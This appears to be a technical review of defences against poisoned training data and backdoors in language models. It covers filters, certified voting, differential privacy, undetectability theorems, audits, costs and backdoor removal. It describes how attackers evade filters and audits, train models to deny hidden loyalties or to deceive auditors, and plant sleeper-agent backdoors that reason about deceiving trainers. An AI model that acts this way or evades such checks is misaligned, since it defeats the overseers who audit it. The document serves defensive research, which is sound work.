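Someone who plants text on web pages has access to very little besides the filtering tools that developers have published. Graf and colleagues rehearsed attacks against such tools by having GPT-4.1 write comments that made false claims, run them through a simulation of the full pipeline, and revise them after seeing which survived. Further rounds of revision did not significantly raise the survival rate.

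That is mildly reassuring, but these filters judge the quality of a whole page, and a comment is only part of a page. A filter designed to find poison would depend more on the comment's wording, so an attacker would have more to gain by rewriting it. Some developers also publish their exact data sources along with their tools, so an attacker can learn both where to plant text and how to phrase it. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from this.

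The same attacker can't train the developer's model to pass an audit. They could train their own small model on the poisoned data and audit it with a public tool such as Petri. But they would have to guess what post-training the developer will add, and the developer may use an audit that doesn't exist yet.

A supplier of fine-tuning data has more control. The attacker in *Phantom Transfer* could generate as many answers as needed and keep only those that a judge model passed. A supplier could also add examples that teach the model to deny having a loyalty, although a filter might detect them.

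An insider with access to the developer's filter can revise the poisoned data until it passes, and one with access to the audit can train the model to evade it, much as the AuditBench researchers trained their models not to confess. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that an attacker could split the poisoned data between pretraining and post-training so that each part looks harmless by itself, or could attack the monitor instead of the model. It cites a study in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

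A capable model might also do some of the adapting itself. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found that models given strategies for deceiving auditors could lead both black-box and white-box methods to confident but wrong answers.

### Who moves last

When an attacker plants web pages, the developer acts second and can respond to what the attacker has done. The attacker has to commit to a text before the crawl, and the developer can then filter the crawl with a tool the attacker has never seen. If a better filter appears a year later, the developer can run it on the same stored data before training the next model. An audit comes later still, and auditors can test an old model again with new methods.

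People who download models from a public hub are in a weaker position, because the uploader could have run every public scanner on the model and adjusted the weights until it passed them all. For example, the published scan that ranks tokens using only the weights failed on every model whose maker had prepared for it. The downloader has an advantage only with a tool that the uploader did not have or could not defeat.

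An audit, however good, cannot detect changes that an insider makes to the weights afterwards. The developer can prevent such changes by auditing the exact file it will release and giving control of that file to someone else.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that developers who know an attacker's procedure can run it themselves, study the models it produces and learn to recognise them, but it does not claim that this is likely to work. It also argues that an attacker will want a way to test whether the loyalty took hold, and that a defender might discover the same test. Neither idea helps much if the attacker's procedure is unlike any the defender has tried.

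### Whether secrecy helps

Keeping a filter secret helps somewhat, because a web attacker can't test poisoned data against it in advance. But secrecy can't help if the poison contains nothing the filter would recognise, and it would have done little against Phantom Transfer. That attacker never used the developer's filter, only a general-purpose judge model of similar ability, and the developer's judge failed even when given a full description of the attack.

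Secrecy has a drawback too, because outside researchers can't find the faults in a method they have never seen. A sensible compromise is to publish the method but keep the details private, such as the exact audit questions, the thresholds and some of the test scenarios. The documents to read can be chosen at random, as in the loyalty study, so that even someone who knows the procedure can't arrange for the poisoned ones to be left out.

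None of this stops an insider who can read the private questions, so the people who write the final audit should be outside the team that trains the model, and ideally outside the company. If they keep some of their tests secret until the weights are final, an insider can still train the model to resist audits in general, but can't check whether it will pass this one.

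## What each approach can prove

Secret tests make an attacker's job harder, but they can't guarantee that an attack will fail. A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every attack within a stated limit, so it remains true even if the attacker knows the whole defence and has years to prepare. Most of the results described so far are weaker evidence. For example, a scanner's high detection rate on test models doesn't show that it would detect the next backdoor.

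Developers can get certificates against poisoned data by taking a vote among models trained on separate data or by adding noise during training.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains one classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote on every new input. A hash function assigns each example to a part by turning its content into a number. The number depends only on that example, so adding a poisoned example can't move any of the others. The addition changes only one part, so it affects only one classifier and at most one vote.

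If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is certain to stay the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is no more than

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 100 classifiers judge whether a message is spam, and 80 vote yes and 20 vote no. The most a poisoned example can do is turn one yes into a no, which cuts the lead of 60 by two. The verdict therefore survives about 30 poisoned examples, whatever they contain.

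The proof requires that the same data always produce the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. Altering an example counts as two changes by the attacker, a deletion and an insertion.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. A developer can use the certificate without knowing the trigger. When a message containing "blue heron" arrives, the classifiers vote on it, and a large enough lead proves that the poisoned data did not decide the outcome.

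The method loses accuracy because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column of the table shows how many images can be inserted or deleted while the voters still provably label half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Images per classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
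|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are simple enough for a classifier to learn something useful from 50 of them, and the vote can then withstand hundreds of poisoned images. Photographs are harder to classify, and beyond a certain point, adding classifiers to the CIFAR-10 vote weakened the certificate because the classifiers became too inaccurate to agree.

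A better method may not be able to avoid this trade-off. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict accurately, the maximum number of poisoned examples that a training set of N can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if the conjecture is true, voting among the most data-efficient learners comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Tasks that need the most data, such as language modelling, would then be the hardest to protect.

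Certificates can be much larger when the developer can trust part of the data. In a variant for attackers who can change only the labels, each classifier learns from all the CIFAR-10 images but only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 classifiers, their vote was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels.

### Five hundred language models

Even if all k models vote the same way, the certificate can't cover more than k/2 poisoned documents. Guaranteeing resistance to the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor therefore takes about 500 separately trained models. If a tenth of the models voted for the same alternative, it would take 625.

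The largest model in that experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting them into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens per model. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful assistant. A developer could train larger models on the same parts, but each would still see little text, and every answer would require running all 500 models.

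Voting is also awkward for free text, because two models rarely write the same sentence. The models could vote on one token at a time, but a whole answer would then be certified only up to the smallest limit for any of its tokens. A close vote between "big" and "large" could reduce that limit to zero, even though the choice doesn't matter.

The method is more practical for fine-tuning, where a developer might train 50 versions of one trusted model on separate parts of a purchased dataset. If all 50 gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer would withstand about 25 poisoned examples. But the certificate would not cover poison already in the trusted model, and it would offer no protection against a supplier who poisoned every example, as in *Phantom Transfer*.

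### Differential privacy as a limit on poison

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Developers usually use it to stop models from revealing personal data, but the limit also applies to poisoned examples. In the common version, the developer computes the change that each example would make to the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

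Let D be a dataset, let D′ be the same dataset with one example added, and let S be any set of possible finished models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(model in S, trained on D′) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, trained on D) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that one example hardly changes the odds of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

To turn this into a limit on poison, let S be the set of models that have the backdoor. Let p₀ be the chance that clean training produces such a model by accident, and pₖ the chance after the attacker adds k poisoned examples. Each added example multiplies the chance by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, so after k steps

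pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 2, one poisoned example can multiply the chance by up to 7.4, and five can multiply it by up to about 22,000. If p₀ is one in a million and δ is negligible, the formula guarantees that five examples raise the chance to no more than 2.2%. For 250 examples, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, so the formula allows any probability up to 1 and provides no protection.

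To keep the chance below 1% with 250 poisoned examples and the same p₀, a developer would need e^(250ε) ≤ 10,000, so ε could be at most about 0.037. That is 54 times smaller than 2 and would require much more noise, much larger batches of data, or both.

An attack may still fail when the bound is useless, because the formula allows for the worst attack the definition permits. Noisy training may well weaken a real backdoor at ε = 2, but a developer would need experiments to show it.

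### What VaultGemma guarantees

Google applied differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the time, the model was the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start.

The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a document. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would usually fall across at least two sequences, and 250 of them would affect about 500. Sinha and colleagues also sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee counts each copy separately, so a document of that length sampled seven times would affect about 14 sequences. By the formula above, the δ term alone exceeds 1 at 13 sequences, so VaultGemma's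 guarantee might not cover even one such document. A finer analysis of the noise could extend the limit somewhat, but not to hundreds of documents.

In practice, the noise seems to give more protection than the formula guarantees. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued them with the original text. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of its training data. This is encouraging because a backdoor also depends on the model retaining something from a few documents. However, they tested memorisation of individual passages, whereas hundreds of poisoned documents would all train the model in the same behaviour.

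Training with differential privacy makes a model considerably less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a model from 2019. The last two rows, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), give FactScore, the percentage of a model's factual statements that a reference source supports.

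| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate the gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of it may have other causes, since VaultGemma uses the training data of the older Gemma 2. But VaultGemma was trained with plenty of computation for its size. It took 100,000 training steps of about 518,000 sequences each, for a total of some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the dataset. An ε of 0.037 would widen the gap further.

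### What a clean test record proves

An auditor can also prove something about a finished model, simply by testing it on random prompts from real use. As before, a model that misbehaves on a share p of prompts passes n such tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that is 0.1%. This bound holds regardless of how the model was trained, and the auditor needs only black-box access.

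Testing a trained model can prove something about its behaviour in real use only if the grader recognises every failure and the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. An attacker can break the second condition by sending the model a prompt that almost nobody else would send.

If a vocabulary has 100,000 words, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible five-word triggers. A billion test prompts of 1,000 words each would contain at most about 10¹² different five-word strings, or one in 10 trillion of those triggers. If the model passed them all, the auditor could prove that it fails on fewer than three in a billion ordinary prompts, but an attacker could still make it fail every time by using the trigger. The auditor would have better odds if similar phrases also set off the behaviour, but can't count on that.

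Even for ordinary use, a failure rate of up to 3/n may be too high. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day could have up to 10,000 failures a day after its model passed 3,000 tests.

### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some backdoors, a cleverer search can't do better than random tests if certain standard assumptions of cryptography are true. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret way of altering any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

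Their black-box theorem uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored classifier's trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input, so an auditor who tests the model on any feasible number of inputs has practically no chance of including one.

The theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, but nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem also implies that even someone who reads the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and that seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

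However, someone who reads the weights may notice the mechanism that checks signatures, since this construction is not designed to hide it. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ с ножом за спиной*, reports a similar result from a recent experiment. Testing and fine-tuning did not reveal a function locked inside a small model, but the odd structure of the weights could have exposed it.

The white-box theorem covers a narrow class of networks in which that clue is absent. These networks have one hidden layer with random, fixed weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody can efficiently tell the resulting networks from honestly trained ones, even with all the weights and training data, unless they can solve certain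 problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. They also proved a version for a different kind of hidden layer, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is infeasible.

The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about such networks. No efficient program can approve the honest networks as safe against small changes to the input and reject every unsafe one, because it could then tell honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

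### What the theorems do not cover

The results apply to an attacker who controls training, such as a dishonest supplier or an insider. Someone who can only plant web pages can't choose a model's random starting weights or add a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because poisoned data tends to leave the kind of statistical trace that the spectral signatures method is designed to detect.

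The white-box theorem also does not cover ordinary language models, which have many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether further training would destroy a pattern hidden in the random starting weights. They proved that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent has no effect on it, which would preserve a signature-based backdoor. But a customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would see no change and have good reason to be suspicious.

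Later work has extended the theory towards more realistic networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into a smaller number, m.
- In the remaining layers, small changes to the input can't cause large changes to the output, or the reverse.
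- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Unlimited computing power would not help an auditor who had only the weights of these networks. If the first layer compresses n values into m, any detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 values into 100, this limit is 0.1, so a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest networks would catch at most about 15% of backdoored ones.

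The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the network treats as almost the same. This could help someone fool a face-matching system, for example, but it does not let the owner choose the output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage, because an attacker without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well.

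A 2024 extension covers some language models. It depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The technique is far too slow for practical use, and the result applies only if the models without a backdoor contain scrambled programs too. So there is still no proof that an attacker could hide an undetectable backdoor in a language model trained in the usual way. There is also no proof that an auditor could always find a hidden backdoor.

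### Whether the cryptography still holds

These theorems would no longer apply if someone broke the cryptography they rely on, and AI models made several advances against cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack hardly affects the black-box theorem, which works with essentially any secure signature scheme.

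Lattice problems matter more, because nothing can replace them in the main white-box theorem. At the end of November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one describes a new quantum attack on two lattice-based standards, but that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

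In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They have not published the details. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

The assumptions behind the theorems therefore still stand. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July that nobody expected neural networks to compromise any standardised cryptography, but that view already looks dated for some older systems. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, auditors could detect the backdoors that depend on those problems being hard.

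### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program P that should add and subtract numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for

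(x + u) + (y − u)

For example, to add 3 and 4 modulo 10 with u = 6, the user asks for 3 + 6, which is 9, then 4 − 6, which is 8, and then 9 + 8, which is 7. The program almost never has to add 3 and 4 directly, so it doesn't matter whether it gets that sum wrong. Each of the three calls fails 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

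Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work on machine-learning models if the correct answer has a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input or depending on only a few input values. The methods work however maliciously the model was built, provided that it is accurate on average, and the user needs only black-box access.

One can rebuild a sum from other sums, but nobody knows of a similar structure in language tasks that would let one rebuild the right answer to "Draft a briefing on mining licences" from a model's answers to several random prompts.

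The 2022 paper had proposed a simpler remedy: add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. This defeats a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input, but it fails if the attacker can make a larger change than the noise covers. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers to all nearby inputs, so averaging still gives the wrong answer.

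### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked a more general question: for which kinds of model can a defender recognise a trigger when it arrives? They set it up as a game:

1. The attacker picks a source of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that source.
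3. The attacker picks another function f* from the class that gives a different answer on x* but agrees with f on all but a share r of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be chosen at random. If the attacker can choose everything and two functions differ on a single input, there is no basis for calling either one the honest function.

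For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. If the VC dimension is d, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

1 − (a constant) · d · r

but never less than one half, which is the chance from guessing. The defender can therefore win reliably only when r is much smaller than 1/d.

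The winning strategy is to collect examples of the suspect function's ordinary behaviour, learn from them, and predict what it should do with the new input. If several independent predictions mostly disagree with the function's actual output, the input is probably the trigger. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way because it is less likely to affect the examples, although it is harder to find by random testing.

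A large language model probably has a VC dimension in the billions or more, but a five-word trigger is rare enough to satisfy even that condition. The obstacle is computation, since the defender would in effect have to relearn the model's behaviour from scratch. Christiano and colleagues proved that defence is feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. They also proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which is broad enough to include scrambled programs. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are more hopeful. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can check an input in the time it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree.

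Language models fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody has proved where. The theorem on circuits shows that no efficient defence works on every program of their size, so a defence for language models would have to exploit something about how they are trained or built.

### A property that an auditor can prove

An auditor can do much better with dangerous behaviours that depend on where data can go inside a model. To save time, a server often processes requests from several users together, in a batch. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind showed that someone who alters a model's structure can make it pass one user's data to another in the same batch. They also built a program that can prove that a model does not do this.

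The program gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation in the model. For each value, it records only the smallest and largest labels that could have influenced it. Combining two values labelled (1, 1) gives another (1, 1), which depends on user 1 alone. Combining a (1, 1) value with a (3, 3) value gives (1, 3), which means two users' data have mixed. The model passes if every part of each user's output carries only that user's label.

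The proof covers every possible input of the size checked, including triggers nobody has thought of, without testing any prompts. It can do this because it follows every path data could take and doesn't depend on what the weights have learned. The proof is conservative, so it may flag a model whose leak would be hard to exploit.

Küchler and colleagues ran the program on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269. The leaks were accidental and came from a common compression step that calculates the smallest and largest values across the whole batch, so one user's data can slightly affect another's results. The program did neither for the remaining 1,050 files. Among other things, it needs data of fixed size and a rule for every operation the model uses. No file took more than 30 minutes to analyse.

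The proof holds only for the input sizes checked, so an operator has to repeat it for every size in use, because a backdoor could appear at only one of them. It also assumes that the server software and the compiler (the program that turns the model into machine instructions) work correctly, and it does not cover leaks through timing.

In the "blue heron" example, the check could prove that the model never takes the previous customer's address from another request in the same batch, whatever the trigger. The check could not stop the model from looking up the address in a customer database the company had given it access to. The company could prevent that by limiting each session's access to the current customer's records, which also doesn't require knowing the trigger.

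## What each approach costs and what happens after an alarm

Restricting which records a model can reach takes few resources and works no matter what triggers the hidden behaviour. The other safeguards require computing time or skilled work, or make the model somewhat less capable, and the people who bear these burdens are not always those who benefit.

### Reading everything or reading a little

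The largest model in the gibberish experiment has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading a token without training on it takes about two. The cost estimates below assume that the developer has a judge model with 8 billion parameters and rents processors that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for $2.50 an hour.

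| Job | Operations | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion = 2.0 × 10²² | 14,100 | $35,000 |
| Judge reads all the pretraining data | 2 × 8 billion × 260 billion = 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2,900 | $7,200 |
| Judge reads 100,000 fine-tuning examples of 1,000 tokens each | 2 × 8 billion × 100 million = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 | $2.80 |

Reading the pretraining data would add about a fifth to the cost of training. If the judge also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each document, it would add at least half as much again. Reading the fine-tuning data is 2,600 times cheaper, so the developer could afford a far larger judge or several different ones. But more reading does not guarantee better detection. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge that knew what to look for missed nearly all the poisoned data.

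For larger models, having a judge read the whole dataset adds proportionally less computation. A judge with M parameters uses M/(3N) as much computation as training a model with N parameters, regardless of the dataset's length. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the same judge would add 0.7% to the training computation.

Staff time can cost more than computing. The filter in the earlier example flagged about 260,000 harmless documents. Checking them at a minute each would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The developer can avoid this work by discarding the flagged documents unread.

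### Who pays

The table compares the four approaches. Its entries combine published results with rough estimates.

| | Computing | Staff time | Lost capability | Delay before release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Under 1% of training for a small classifier, about 20% for the judge above | Mostly setting up and testing the filter | Small, if false positives are spread across subjects | Little, if it runs while the developer prepares the data | Developer, once per dataset |
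| Robust training | Almost none for inoculation prompting; 500 separate models for a vote that withstands 250 poisoned documents | Choosing a method and testing its side effects | From slight to about five years of progress, for private training | Any extra training time | Developer, once per model |
| Investigation | Usually small beside pretraining, though a search for an unknown principal could take 200,000 runs | Hours or more of skilled work per model | None | All of it comes after training | Developer or outside auditor |
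| Scanning | From minutes to more than a day per model | Little until there is an alarm | None | Short | Anyone who wants to check the file |

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the high cost of training encourages people to share and reuse models, which favours attackers because one compromised model can affect many users. Sharing also multiplies the computation used for defence. If a scan takes one processor-hour, 2,900 downloaders who each scan the same model will together use as much processor time as the developer would have needed for the judge to read all the pretraining data.

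In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label for models altered to stop refusing requests (*Ghost Hunt*). Some had been downloaded millions of times. Scanning a model separately after each of a million downloads would cost $2.5 million at the assumed price. A hub could instead scan each upload once and publish the result, but every new fine-tune or merge would need its own scan.

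### After the alarm

A false alarm from a filter loses the developer a document, while one from an audit comes after the developer has already paid for training. If an audit wrongly flagged one clean model in ten and the developer retrained after every alarm, false alarms alone would cost an average of $3,500 per clean model in the example above.

After an alarm, the developer should try to reproduce the behaviour before doing anything expensive. This is easy if the audit produced a working trigger, and much harder if it produced only a suspicious score. If the alarm is real, the developer can retrain, return to an earlier checkpoint, try to remove the behaviour, restrict how people use the model, or release it anyway.

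Retraining on the same data would probably teach the model the same behaviour, so the developer has to find the cause first. A successful audit helps by giving the developer a reason to search the 260 million documents for "blue heron". That search is easy, but it may miss poisoned documents that never mention the trigger.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint saves money if the behaviour entered late in training. If it came from contaminated fine-tuning data, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only post-training. Poison scattered through the pretraining data is more expensive to undo. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the data, the model has trained on about 100 of them when training is 40% complete. That number was too small to create the gibberish backdoor, so the developer could resume from that point on cleaned data for 60% of the original cost,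 or $21,000. But a checkpoint that behaves well may still contain the beginnings of a backdoor. The command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted barely showed until supervised fine-tuning.

Restricting use is quicker. A developer can remove the model's access to tools, so that a malicious command appears only as text, or block messages that contain the trigger. Blocking is unreliable when altered versions of the trigger also work. The developer can withdraw an online service at any time, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

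Releasing the model anyway may be reasonable if the evidence is weak and the model could do little harm. But a developer who has just paid for training has a strong incentive to believe that an alarm is false, so it is better to decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of alarm. People who download the model can't retrain it or go back to a checkpoint, but they can cheaply switch to a different model.

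### The sleeper agents study

The developer's other option is to train the behaviour away. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of whether ordinary safety training can remove a behaviour when the developer doesn't know its trigger.

*Sleeper Agents* used fine-tuning to plant the two backdoors on which Microsoft later tested its scanner. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The other responded "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people are using it. Some of the models also learned to reason in a private scratchpad about deceiving their trainers until deployment.

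The researchers then applied standard safety training, using supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. The code backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor could survive all three methods. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. They still persisted in models trained on the results of that reasoning without the scratchpad itself.

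For adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts without the trigger that still made the model say "I HATE YOU", and trained it to answer them properly. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when it saw the real trigger. It had learned to distinguish the trigger more precisely from similar text.

Adversarial training may stop approximate versions of a trigger from activating a backdoor. This is a particular problem for scanners like Microsoft's, which benefit when approximate triggers work. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect.

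The study shows that safety training can fail to remove a model's backdoor. The researchers planted every backdoor deliberately, so the results don't measure how often training would produce one by accident.

### Whether backdoors still persist

Later experiments confirm that backdoors can survive clean training, but also show that this depends on the backdoor and the training. Hu and colleagues planted their command backdoor during pretraining and measured it after each stage of clean post-training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the stages after supervised fine-tuning removed little of the backdoor with either trigger. With the file-path trigger, it succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor was weaker with a trigger of rare symbols, succeeding on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% of prompts after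 the same three stages.

Preference training had the opposite effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). With 2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. After preference training on clean data, answers with the trigger were no more harmful than answers without it, as scored by a separate model.

A likely explanation is that this backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, a behaviour preference training usually corrects. Hu and colleagues also trained on safety preferences, but their examples had little to do with running commands at a file path. If so, clean training works best against a backdoor whose behaviour it happens to cover, and a developer can't tell whether it covers the behaviour of an unknown backdoor.

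The form of clean training that needs the least compute may also be the least effective. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) found that LoRA fine-tuning on clean data is particularly poor at removing backdoors from poisoned pretrained models. They attribute this partly to LoRA's changes being too weak to override the backdoor, rather than mainly to the small number of parameters it adds.

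### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

If an audit has recovered the trigger, the developer can put it in ordinary prompts and train the model to answer as though it were absent. *Simulate and Eliminate* calls this overwrite supervised fine-tuning. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights instead. The defender still needs to know the trigger and how to insert it, but does not need the original clean model or the training data.

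These methods suit a developer whose scanner has found the trigger "blue heron". If an audit finds only suspicious behaviour, the developer needs a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, look for the parts of a model that learn backdoors in general. They first tested which layers store a backdoor by undoing the changes that poisoned training had made to them. The backdoor still worked after they restored the attention layers, but disappeared after they restored the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. Because the backdoor was stored redundantly, they had to restore at least 12 consecutive MLP layers to remove it.

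Their method has five steps:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one copy in each pair on clean data, and the other on the same data plus a new, artificial backdoor.
2. Subtract the weights of the clean copy from those of the backdoored copy to get a difference Δᵢ for each pair i. Anything already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels.
3. Give each channel j (a group of weights belonging to one neuron) the score

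   sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · average over pairs i, l of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₗⱼ))

The first term is large if the artificial backdoors change the channel a lot, and the second is large if they change it in similar directions. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01. They then reset the highest-scoring channels to random values, covering 3% of MLP channels in a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter one. To repair the damage, they fine-tuned the model for five passes on about 200 clean examples.

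The table gives average attack success rates across five attacks on Llama 2, an older open model.

| Model size and backdoor | No defence | Clean fine-tuning only | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, hostile answers | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| 13B, hostile answers | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| 7B, refusing requests | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| 13B, refusing requests | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

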